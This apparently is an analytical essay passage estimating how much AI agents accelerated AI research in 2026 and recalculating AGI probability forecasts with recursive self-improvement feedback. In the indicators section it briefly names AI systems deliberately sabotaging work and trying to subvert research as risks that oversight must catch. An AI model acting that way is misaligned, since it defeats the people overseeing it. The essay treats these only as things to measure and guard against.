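AI agents seem to do much worse at research without a scoring rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two not-yet-published research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question. The contrast with Anthropic's project is still informative, because agents working on the supervision problem could check their progress against a score, whereas the open-ended questions required them to recognise a convincing answer. Running time would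 credit the agents with every hour they spent on the two rejected results. The right credit is lower than that, but not necessarily zero, because an average human researcher also produces some work that colleagues reject.

### What staff think and how fast the whole company moves

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic limited the question to projects that people would have been working on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. It expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties.

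There are good reasons for this caution. In METR's trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful agents are now, but it is still a reason to be wary of self-reports. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It considered the survey weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic's argument failed to account for the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it.

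Anthropic's estimates for its research as a whole are much lower than its staff's estimates for themselves. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration.

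Three things could explain why people report producing four times as much while research goes less than twice as fast. They may be overestimating, as the programmers did. They may have answered as if each of them had become four people, which would be a parallel uplift of 4. That gives a speed-up of 2 when λ is 0.5, so a true figure somewhat below 4 would match the company's estimate quite well. Or the fourfold gain may be real but limited to the parts of the job that AI does well.

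Anthropic's account of its bottlenecks supports the last explanation. As the company produced more code, human code review became a constraint. It also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. AI may relieve some of the pressure on reviewers, since Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before merging it. In a retrospective test, such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Extra labour and computing power could each explain part of the increase.

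The same gap between activity and results appears in ordinary software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September. If an eightfold increase in code translated into results at the same rate, it would raise output by a factor of about 1.7, compared with the 2.83 that Kwa calculated by treating coding as half of research. This is only a rough check, because releases aren't research results and the 180% is a maximum, but it suggests that estimates based on the amount of code are more likely to be too high than too low.

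METR, an outside organisation with access to Anthropic's internal evidence, also examined the question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed METR to share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Greater access would therefore let outsiders check the companies' reasoning, but it would not by itself produce a precise estimate of uplift.

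### Indicators that would narrow the estimate

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 indicators in March 2026. Four of them concern human oversight of AI systems: whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage, whether models tend to misbehave, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. The other ten would help show how much research AI does, and the companies have since published partial data on a few of them.

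| Indicator | What exists | How it could help the count |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Many benchmarks, mainly for software engineering | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams | A few experiments on a limited range of tasks | Uplift |
| Fall in the computing needed for a given performance | Methods and some estimates | Speed-up |
| Staff views on productivity | Company surveys, including Anthropic's poll | Uplift or speed-up, depending on the question |
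| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A proposed set of survey questions | Share of tasks AI does |
| How researchers divide their time | A proposal for tracking software | Time saved, and time spent on supervision |
| Number and performance of researchers | Personnel records inside companies, and some public sources | Human total to which AI labour is an addition |
| Uses of computing power | One week of figures from Anthropic, on safety research | Cost of running AI researchers |
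| Computing's share of research spending | Accounts inside companies | Spending conversion |
| Actions AI may take without approval | A proposal for permission lists | Share of tasks AI does alone |

Several possible measures of AI research labour would be hard to interpret. The number of human researchers could stay high or even rise while AI did more of the work, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, human labour may become more valuable until automation is complete. Staff surveys can miss gains on tasks that researchers no longer regard as part of their job. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance can fall because of better data or larger training runs, so a faster fall would not prove that AI labour caused it.

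According to Anthropic's published figures, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a week in July 2026 went to safety work. Within research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. These figures don't show how much computing power went to running AI researchers and how much to running their experiments, which a forecaster needs to know to convert spending into research labour.

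Time tracking would probably help the most. It would replace the invented percentages in the calculation from Anthropic's index with measured ones and show how many hours people spend instructing agents and checking their work. If researchers at one company needed 60% of their former time for collaborative tasks, the range of 1.4 to 2.9 would narrow to about 1.9. Chan and colleagues rate time tracking as moderately feasible, with employees' privacy as one of the main obstacles. It wouldn't measure the quality of the results, so an experiment comparing people with and without AI on real research would still be valuable.

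### A range for uplift

Anthropic's statements about its overall pace are the best starting point, because they cover all research, not just code, and are less flattering than its other figures. With λ at 0.5, the uplift is at least 1.3 if "significantly faster" means a speed-up of at least 1.15, and below 4 if the speed-up is below 2. The central estimate, an uplift of 2, corresponds to research going 1.4 times as fast. It is close to the middle result from the automation index and to the higher estimate from OpenAI's spending. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because each of those calculations uses at least one assumed number that could have been different.

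The upper limit depends heavily on λ. If λ is 0.7, a speed-up below 2 implies an uplift below 2.7, and if λ is 0.3, the limit rises to 10. Someone who thinks scarce chips hold research back should therefore allow for more AI labour than a limit of 4 implies, but expect that labour to achieve less. The lower limit is uncertain because Anthropic has to guess how fast it would have moved without AI, and its researchers have little recent experience of working without it.

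The estimate describes the second half of 2026, and AI's contribution was growing quickly that year. OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in running time only around June, and most of the rise in Anthropic's index came between February and August. To count the researcher-years that AI added during 2026, a forecaster needs the year's average uplift. If uplift rose steadily from 1.2 in January to 2.2 in December, the average was 1.7, so AI added 0.7 researcher-years for each human one. Using December's figure for the whole year would give 1.2.

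Davidson's count also covers AI researchers everywhere, most of whom work outside the leading companies and may have weaker models, smaller token budgets and less practice with agents. If a tenth of all AI researchers have an uplift of 2 and the rest have 1.2, the average for the field is about 1.3. A range of 1.1 to 2 seems defensible. Weighting researchers by how much they contribute to progress would raise the average, because the leading companies would then make up more than a tenth of the total.

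## How far does adding AI labour move the probability?

Adding AI labour raises the probability of AGI slightly if AI keeps supplying the same share of research, and much more if its contribution keeps multiplying. On Davidson's central inputs, ten more years of purely human research give a 5.0% chance of AGI. The chance is 7.2% if AI doubles the research effort from the first day and then grows only as fast as human research. It is 29% if AI labour grows so fast that cumulative research effort ends up a thousand times what humans alone would have produced.

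Davidson's 2021 report does not include AI labour in any of its forecasts, so these are new calculations from its inputs. They count only the AI labour that exceeds what ordinary tools add in other fields, and they assume how fast that labour grows. This assumption calls for caution because, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the response of research effort to more capable AI is the hardest link in its model to measure.

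### The forecast in doublings

A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year with one virtual success amounts to one imaginary success and 299 imaginary years of failure. A typical field, growing at 4.3% a year, doubles its cumulative effort (R) every 16.5 years, so those 299 years are worth 18.2 failed doublings. AI research, growing at 11%, doubles R every 6.6 years. The 70 years from 1956 to the end of 2026 therefore contain another 10.5 doublings, which all count as failures if AGI has not arrived by then. Together they make 28.7, and the chance of AGI within m further doublings is

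m/(28.7 + m)

This is the earlier formula for a run of trials, with every term divided by the number of trials in a doubling.

The formula should reproduce Davidson's own forecast for 2020–2036. By the end of 2020 there had been 9.6 failed doublings instead of 10.5, so 28.7 becomes 27.8. The next 16 years contain 2.4 doublings, and 2.4/(27.8 + 2.4) is 8.0%. The same method also comes close to the results that Davidson published for other inputs:

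| Inputs for 2020–2036 | Davidson's result | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 13% | 13% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Half a virtual success | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| Start date of 2000 | 10% | 10% |

(With half a virtual success, the imaginary failures fall by half, to 9.1 doublings. The chance becomes 1 − √(B/(B + m)), where B is the total of imaginary and real failures.)

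The calculations below start at the end of 2026 and leave out earlier AI labour. Including it would make little difference. If AI added 0.3 researcher-years for each human one throughout 2026, R would be about 3% larger, less than a twentieth of a doubling.

### AI labour that keeps pace with people

Ten years of growth at 11% a year multiply R by 2.84, or 1.5 doublings, which gives the 5.0% chance for people alone. In that time, people add 1.84 times all the work done so far. If AI doubles their effort throughout, they add 3.68 times the work done so far, and R ends at 4.68 times its present size. That is 2.2 doublings, which gives a 7.2% chance.

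The table gives the same calculation for other uplifts, each starting at once and lasting for the whole decade.

| Lasting uplift | Doublings, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (people only) | 1.5 | 5.0% |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 5.3% |
| 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 13% |

Evidence from 2026 suggested an uplift of about 1.3 across the field, with a range of 1.1 to 2. If uplift stayed at 1.3, counting AI labour would raise the ten-year forecast by less than one percentage point. If it were 2, the increase would be about two points. Even if every AI researcher had an uplift of 4, the highest that seemed plausible for the leading companies, the forecast would be less than double the human-only figure.

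### Why a constant uplift stops adding trials

The number of trials in a year depends on how large that year's work is compared with all earlier work. After many years of 11% annual growth, past effort equals about 9.6 years of work at today's rate, so people alone add about 11% to R in the next year. With an uplift of 2, people and AI systems together add 22%, and the year contains nearly twice as many trials.

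That advantage fades because the extra work adds to the total against which later work is measured. Compared with people alone, an uplift of 2 adds 0.14 of a doubling after one year, 0.49 after five, 0.72 after ten and 0.91 after twenty. R eventually approaches twice what it would have been, a gain of at most one doubling, and its growth rate falls back towards 11% a year.

A lasting uplift of U eventually adds log₂U doublings. An uplift of 1,000 adds ten, and then the forecast goes back to gaining one doubling every 6.6 years. How quickly the doublings arrive depends on the field's past growth. If AI research had been growing at only 3% a year, all past work would equal nearly 34 years of work at today's rate, and a new uplift would take much longer to add its doublings. At 21% growth, past work would equal about five years at today's rate.

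If AI labour grows faster than the human workforce, it adds new doublings every year. Once AI does most of the research, R grows about as fast as AI labour. If AI labour doubles every year, it then adds one doubling a year, nearly seven times as many as human growth adds.

The next table shows three possible values of R at the end of 2036, compared with the value people alone would have reached. The second column shows how fast AI labour would have to grow to reach each value if it starts at 0.3 researcher-years for each human researcher-year.

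| R in 2036 compared with people alone | Yearly growth of AI labour | Doublings, 2026–2036 | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | No AI labour | 1.5 | 5.0% |
| 10 times | 1.9-fold | 4.8 | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 3.2-fold | 11.5 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.7-fold | 21.4 | 43% |

A millionfold increase in effort (R) makes AGI less than nine times as likely. Each tenfold increase adds 3.3 doublings, but each doubling is less likely to succeed than the one before, because more failures have preceded it.

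*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a growth rate to try. In what it calls a conservative estimate, the number of effective researchers grows fivefold during the decade after AI research effort matches human effort. This must mean fivefold each year, because a fivefold rise over the whole decade would improve technology by less than half under the paper's own equation, whereas the paper finds a roughly 50-fold improvement, which it describes as more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

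If AI effort matched human effort at the end of 2026 and then grew fivefold a year until 2036, R would double 19.3 times, which gives a 40% chance of AGI. A shortcut gives almost the same answer. In a typical field, 300 years of research growing at 4.3% a year would give 18.2 doublings, or a 39% chance. The match helps check the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence for the forecast, because both calculations use the same kind of growth equation and assume that effective researchers can keep multiplying for ten years.

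### Five years of tenfold growth

With faster growth over a shorter period, AI labour can suddenly come to dominate the count. If it starts at a tenth of human effort and grows smoothly by a factor of ten each year, it overtakes the human workforce after about a year and equals 10,000 times the present workforce after five years.

| End of year | Doublings since 2026 | Chance of AGI by then | Chance with people only |
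|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2028 | 0.7 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 2029 | 2.6 | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| 2030 | 5.5 | 16% | 2.1% |
| 2031 | 8.8 | 24% | 2.6% |

AI labour grows from a tenth of human effort to almost the same amount in the first year, but it hardly changes that year's probability because a year's work is still small compared with the work already done. Most of the probability comes in the last three years. The chance of AGI in any single year, if it hasn't already arrived, still never exceeds about 9%, because failures have also accumulated quickly by the time AI labour is adding more than three doublings a year.

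The timing also matters when a forecaster rules out AGI in the near future, as Davidson suggests for people who think current systems are too weak. Ruling it out for the first two years lowers the chance for 2031 from 2.6% to 1.5% with human labour alone, but only from 24% to 22% with AI labour, because few of the trials then fall in those two years.

The 24% assumes that AI labour grows smoothly. If it rose in yearly steps instead, from a tenth of today's human effort throughout the first year to 1,000 times today's human effort throughout the fifth, the probability would be 19%. When growth is this fast, a forecaster should state which date the starting level applies to.

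A limit on what AI can contribute matters much more. If people still had to do a tenth of all research tasks, and the tasks had to stay in fixed proportions, uplift could never exceed 10. Even if AI labour kept growing tenfold a year, after about two years the extra systems would have nothing useful to do, and uplift would stay constant, as in the earlier case. The chance of AGI by 2031 would then be 8%.

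### Duplicated work delays the extra trials

These calculations count every researcher-year in full. To allow for duplicated work, a forecaster can raise each year's total labour L to the parallelisation exponent λ before adding up the years:

Q = sum of L^λ over time

A trial is now a 1% increase in Q instead of R, so the calibration must also include the exponent λ. A typical field's Q grows at λ times 4.3% a year, so 299 years contain only λ times as many doublings as before. The number of failed trials since 1956 and the number of doublings still to come shrink by the same factor. In the formula for people alone, λ therefore cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the ten-year chance stays at 5.0%.

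A lasting uplift of U multiplies each year's contribution by U^λ, so Q eventually becomes U^λ times as large, which is λ × log₂U extra doublings. Because of the new calibration, each doubling of Q is worth 1/λ original doublings of R. The eventual gain is therefore log₂U original doublings, the same as without the exponent.

However, it takes longer to arrive. If λ is 0.5, the workforce's past contributions to Q equal about 19 years at today's rate instead of 9.6, so each new year adds proportionally less. After ten years, an uplift of 2 has added 0.45 of an original doubling, compared with 0.72 when λ is 1, and the chance of AGI is 6.4% instead of 7.2%.

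The delay matters more when AI labour grows quickly and the forecast covers only a few years. With λ at 0.5, the chance in the five-year case falls from 24% to 15%. AI labour still eventually supplies about 3.3 original doublings a year, but it takes longer to outweigh past research. Someone forecasting a sudden surge in AI labour therefore needs a value for λ.

Leaving λ out of the calibration would be a mistake, because the forecaster would be comparing Q, which grows more slowly than R, with a typical field whose researchers are assumed never to get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, this error would lower the human-only forecast from 5.0% to about 3%.

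### Compared with the other inputs

The first-trial probability was the most important input in Davidson's original forecast. The next table shows how the ten-year forecast changes when each input varies on its own. The last three columns compare R at the end of 2036 with what people alone would have reached.

| Change to the central case | People only | Lasting uplift of 2 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
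|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 7.2% | 14% | 29% | 43% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 8.3% | 12% | 23% | 41% | 56% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 6.3% | 14% | 23% |
| Half a virtual success | 3.6% | 5.2% | 10% | 21% | 31% |
| Start date of 2000 | 6.4% | 9.2% | 18% | 34% | 49% |
| Typical growth of 8.6% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 9.5% | 20% | 32% |

When only human researchers are counted, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast probability of AGI by four. A lasting uplift of 2 from AI labour multiplies it by less than 1.5 in every row, so at current levels of AI labour, the choice of first-trial probability still matters more. Starting from 1/300, a lasting uplift of about 2.8 would raise the forecast as much as switching to 1/100 does. Starting from 1/1000, it would take an uplift of nearly 7 to reach the 5.0% that the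 central case gives without AI labour.

Rapid growth reverses the order. In the central case, the thousandfold increase in R multiplies the probability by nearly six, and the millionfold increase by more than eight. The first-trial probability also matters less in relative terms as AI labour grows. In the millionfold case, the result for 1/100 is only 2.4 times the result for 1/1000. But the gap between them is 33 percentage points, up from 6 with human researchers only, so two forecasters whose estimates barely differ for human research alone could disagree strongly when they include a large amount of AI labour.

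Past failures limit how far optimism about the first trial can raise the forecast. According to a note in Open Philanthropy's edition of Davidson's report, doubling a very small first-trial probability roughly doubles the chance of AGI by 2036, while doubling a large one has less effect. The same limit applies here, but AI labour raises it. If we removed all the imaginary failures, the ten-year chance would be 12.5% with people only, 52% in the thousandfold case and 67% in the millionfold case. With a 1956 start date and one virtual success, an initial belief that AGI is easy can't raise the forecast beyond these figures.

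The number of virtual successes matters more when the forecast includes AI labour. Halving it takes 1.4 percentage points off the human-only forecast, but 8 points off the thousandfold case and 12 off the millionfold case. This is because the number determines how much each failure lowers the estimate, and AI labour adds many more possible failures to the same ten years. Davidson notes a similar pattern in forecasts for more distant years.

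These figures are for the researcher-year prior alone. Davidson initially gives that prior a weight of 30% in his overall estimate, so the rise from 2.6% to 24% in the five-year case would add only about six percentage points to that estimate, before the weights are updated.

### The trial definition limits the effect

The calculation assumes that equal percentage increases in R have the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This assumption is missing from the table but affects the results more than anything in it. It is why a thousandfold increase in research raises the probability only about sixfold. Other definitions of a trial give very different results, even when each starts from the same 5.0% for people alone.

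Davidson considered and rejected a definition in which each researcher-year is a separate trial. A lasting 1,000-fold uplift would then mean a thousand times as many trials in the decade and about a 98% chance of AGI, compared with 27% under his preferred definition.

He also tried a definition in which the number of trials in a year is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year. He thought its results looked plausible but found it harder to justify. It would be supported by one variant of the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which ideas don't get harder to find as technology advances and the growth rate of technology is proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If AI research has about 50,000 people, a 1,000-fold uplift adds only about two thirds more trials each year, and the ten-year chance rises from 5.0% to about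 8%.

The logarithmic definition also changes how a higher level of effort differs from faster growth. A constant uplift would add the same number of extra trials every year, because earlier work would no longer reduce the value of new work. But each further multiplication of AI labour would add very little.

Davidson's preferred definition has the best support of the three, since it follows from a growth equation that fits the twentieth century and from his assumption about equal percentage steps in technology. But that evidence comes from workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, so it is a weak guide to one that grows tenfold. A forecaster can allow for this by mixing definitions, as Davidson mentions. With a lasting uplift of 1,000, giving the rejected definition a weight of 10% today would raise the chance of AGI from 27% to 34%.

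## What happens when AI progress itself increases AI labour?

The fast-growth forecasts above assumed that AI labour multiplies by some factor every year. Part of that growth would come from the research itself, because better AI does more research, which leads to better AI. Adding this loop to Davidson's method introduces one new quantity, the feedback strength, which determines whether the forecast rises by a few percentage points or goes to 100%. Most estimates suggest that the loop was too weak in 2026 to keep AI progress accelerating by itself. But these estimates are rough, and the loop gets stronger as AI does a larger share of the research.

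### The feedback equation

The amount of research that AI systems do depends on how much computing power they run on, K, and how much research they do per unit of computing power. Suppose research per unit is proportional to A^χ, where A is the level of AI technology and χ sets how strongly research per unit rises with A. If χ is 1, doubling A doubles the research that the same chips can do.

In the growth equation behind the method, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is cumulative effort. AI labour is therefore proportional to K × R^(χ/(1−φ)), and adding the human researchers, H, gives

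dR/dt = H + cK·R^s, with s = χ/(1−φ)

The constant c converts the work into researcher-years, and s is the feedback strength. The value of φ must exclude AI's help with research, because the second term already includes it.

s is the number of times AI labour doubles on the same chips each time R doubles. If φ is 0.5, doubling R makes A four times as large. With χ at 0.25, the same chips then do 1.4 times as much research, so s is 0.5. With χ at 0.75, they do 2.8 times as much, so s is 1.5.

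### With a fixed supply of chips

If AI systems do all the research and K stays constant, R grows at the rate cK·R^(s−1). Each doubling of R multiplies that rate by 2^(s−1), so the rate falls if s is below 1 and rises if s is above 1. The table starts with AI labour that adds 10% a year to R.

| s | First doubling of R | Second | Third | R becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | never |
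| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.2 | 6.5 years | 5.6 years | 4.9 years | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 10 years |

When s is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If people are also doing research and their number grows at 11% a year, AI labour gradually falls behind human labour, because it grows only s times as fast as R. When s is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

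When s is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The chance of AGI within m further doublings, m/(28.7 + m), approaches 100% as m goes to infinity. However, that period can be long. If AI labour starts by adding a fraction g to R each year, the period lasts 1/((s − 1)g) years, which is 50 years when s is 1.2 and g is 10%.

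*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a related model, which uses a "reproduction number" to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. The number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and a field can also progress rapidly without reaching that threshold.

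No real quantity of research becomes infinite, so the 100% figure depends on the equation holding forever. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, gives reasons to expect temporary "growth spurts" instead. Some algorithms are already close to their limit. For example, a program that uses its chips at 50% efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. With other algorithms, AI improves only one of two necessary processes, so the other process limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

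A burst of growth in R that then stops raises the forecast much less than runaway growth would. If R rose a thousandfold in one burst and then stopped growing, the chance of AGI during the burst would be 26%. A millionfold burst would give 41% and a billionfold burst 51%. So even a forecaster who is sure that s is above 1 needs to estimate how far R would grow before it stopped.

Cunningham and his co-authors also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become superhuman at optimising code while remaining mediocre at work that is hard to check. Davidson's method ignores this distinction and treats every 1% of research effort as a trial with the same chance of producing AGI. If runaway progress were confined to narrow abilities, the method would add many trials and give each too high a chance of success.

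### With a growing supply of chips

AI labour can grow quickly even with weak feedback, because the supply of chips is growing. Suppose that K grows at a steady rate g and s is below 1. Once AI does nearly all the research, R grows at the rate cK·R^(s−1). For that rate to hold steady, the growth of K has to cancel the slowdown from R^(s−1), which happens when

growth rate of R = g/(1 − s)

At s = 0.5, effort eventually doubles twice in the time that the chips double once. The economists cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If the capacity that runs AI researchers grew at that pace, R would eventually grow 3.3², or about 11-fold, a year. The tenfold growth that looked extreme as an assumption could therefore result from a moderate s and computing capacity that keeps growing at its current rate.

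R takes some years to reach that pace. The next table starts at the end of 2026 with an uplift of 1.3 across the field. In it, the number of people grows 11% a year and the chips for AI labour grow 3.3-fold a year, with no adjustment for duplicated work.

| s | R at the end of 2031, compared with 2026 | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.7 times | 2.6% |
| 0 (no feedback) | 12 times | 11% |
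| 0.5 | 40 times | 16% |
| 0.75 | 180 times | 21% |
| 1 | 37,000 times | 35% |
| 1.2 | infinite after about 4.4 years | 100% |

When the feedback strength, s, is below about 0.75, growth in chips contributes more to the forecast than the feedback does. Chips alone raise the chance from 2.6% to 11%, and an s of 0.5 adds only five percentage points. When s is between 0.75 and 1.2, the result depends almost entirely on its value, and no available estimate of s is precise enough to choose between 21% and 100%.

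The assumption about chips could be wrong in either direction. Companies can run more AI researchers by moving chips from other uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't last, because a share can't exceed 100%. Power, capital or the size of the economy may also slow the growth of total compute. Larger training runs have the opposite effect, since they make AI systems more capable even when algorithms don't improve.

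### The returns to software research

The literature on a "software intelligence explosion", meaning runaway progress through better algorithms on fixed chips, usually works with a quantity called r. It is the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, write it as λ/β, where λ is the parallelisation exponent and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the notation used here, β is 1 − φ, so

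s = χ × r

The usual rule that software progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 assumes that χ is 1, which means that doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the software improvements also make each of them better at research, χ is above 1, and progress could keep accelerating even with an r of 0.8.

Early evidence concerned the part of the loop that does not involve AI labour, so it leaves open what happens once AI systems do the research. According to the economists, a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho and a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought both found that past discoveries alone don't make software progress accelerate. In other words, both found that φ is below 1 in software, as Davidson's definition of a trial requires.

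When a field grows steadily, r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a system needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several estimates of efficiency growth, and puts the growth in staff at leading companies at two- to threefold a year. The last two columns follow from these figures.

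| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r if inputs triple each year | r if inputs double each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small systems | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), largest systems | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

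The range from 0.4 to 3.3 is wide partly because the rows measure different things. The first three cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while the last two cover all the methods used to build a system. The compute used for leading models has also been uncertain since 2024, so recent efficiency gains are hard to separate from the effects of larger training runs.

If better algorithms help mainly at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' finding suggests, then part of the measured progress depended on training runs getting larger. An r estimated while they were growing would be too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. The economists give an extreme example in which algorithms help only up to the amount of training compute available, so progress stalls no matter how many AI researchers are at work.

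Ho and Whitfill reach a lower figure by treating compute as a separate research input. According to an automated summary of their article on the Effective Altruism Forum, they use continuous annual growth rates of 1.1 for algorithms, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute. With a weight of two thirds on compute, total inputs grew at 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.95. But if the amount of compute is fixed, only labour can grow, and because its weight is one third, the effective return falls to about 0.3.

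That last step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. If they are stronger complements, the effective return falls further as AI labour increases.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and his co-authors call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour and compute stay fixed. As long as people do part of the research, this takes more than an s above 1. A 1% rise in R increases AI labour by s%, but it increases total effort by s% multiplied by AI's share of that effort. Growth speeds up only if total effort rises by more than 1%, so the condition is

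s × AI's share of research effort > 1

With an uplift of 1.3, AI does 23% of the work, and s would have to exceed 4.3 for the loop to sustain itself. With an uplift of 2, s would have to exceed 2, and with an uplift of 4, about 1.3. A loop that is far from self-sustaining today could therefore become self-sustaining as uplift rises, even if s stays the same.

The economists estimated the left side of this condition from data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points, and that r is 1. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

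They compare this with Claude's record. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had since multiplied research productivity by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, each point would have added about 9%. The strength of the loop would then be about 0.56, below the 1 required by the condition above.

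The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With an uplift of 2, the same calculation gives a strength of 0.28, and counting compute as a separate input would reduce the strength further. However, 9% is an average over the whole period, and the early points may have added almost nothing and the latest ones much more. This is why the economists say the loop appears to be strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

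The conclusion also depends on r being 1. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A true gain of 9% would then mean that the loop is already self-sustaining. This requires both the highest estimate of progress and the full fourfold uplift. With an uplift of 2, the loop's strength would be only about 0.6.

The paper's second way of estimating χ starts from the value of AI labour, treating a more capable system as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. An older comparison of training and running costs implies that this effect is fairly strong. Combined with the ECI figures, it gives a χ between about 1 and 2. If r is 1, s would be in the same range. If running AI researchers took up 10% of research spending, the strength of the loop today would be between 0.1 and 0.2. The 10% is only illustrative, because no company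 publishes the real figure.

The two routes put the present strength of the loop anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The second also implies that the strength will rise towards s as AI takes over from people and its share of spending grows. If experiments permanently take two thirds of the budget, AI labour can't exceed the other third, and the strength levels off at 0.3 to 0.65. If AI labour could replace most experiments too, the strength could pass 1. The estimate of χ uses data from 2023 and combines two studies of different tasks, so it only weakly supports any particular limit.

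The economists also consider loops through revenue, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Their condition for sustained acceleration adds the strengths of all the loops, so a research loop of 0.56 would be enough if the revenue loops added more than 0.44. Estimating the revenue loops requires five more quantities, and there is little evidence for most of them. These loops also work more slowly than software improvements, because chips take time to build.

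### How takeoff models fill in the equation

Takeoff models represent the same loop in more detail. They replace the constant c and the exponent χ with assumptions about which tasks AI can do at each level of progress, and they produce dates for particular milestones instead of a probability per doubling of effort.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, contains an early model of this feedback. It ties AI's abilities to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, and that research raises effective compute further. The main assumption is that enough growth in effective compute would lead from current systems to AGI. An isolated forecaster like the one Davidson imagined in 2021 could not make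 this assumption, because it requires evidence about how AI works.

METR's simpler model keeps the same loop with fewer parts. Its main inputs are the growth of compute and research labour, the returns to research, and the share of research tasks that AI does, f, which follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. This choice has a convenient consequence. If the curve runs along the logarithm of effective compute, E, the formula for uplift becomes

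1/(1 − f) = 1 + (E/E₀)^v

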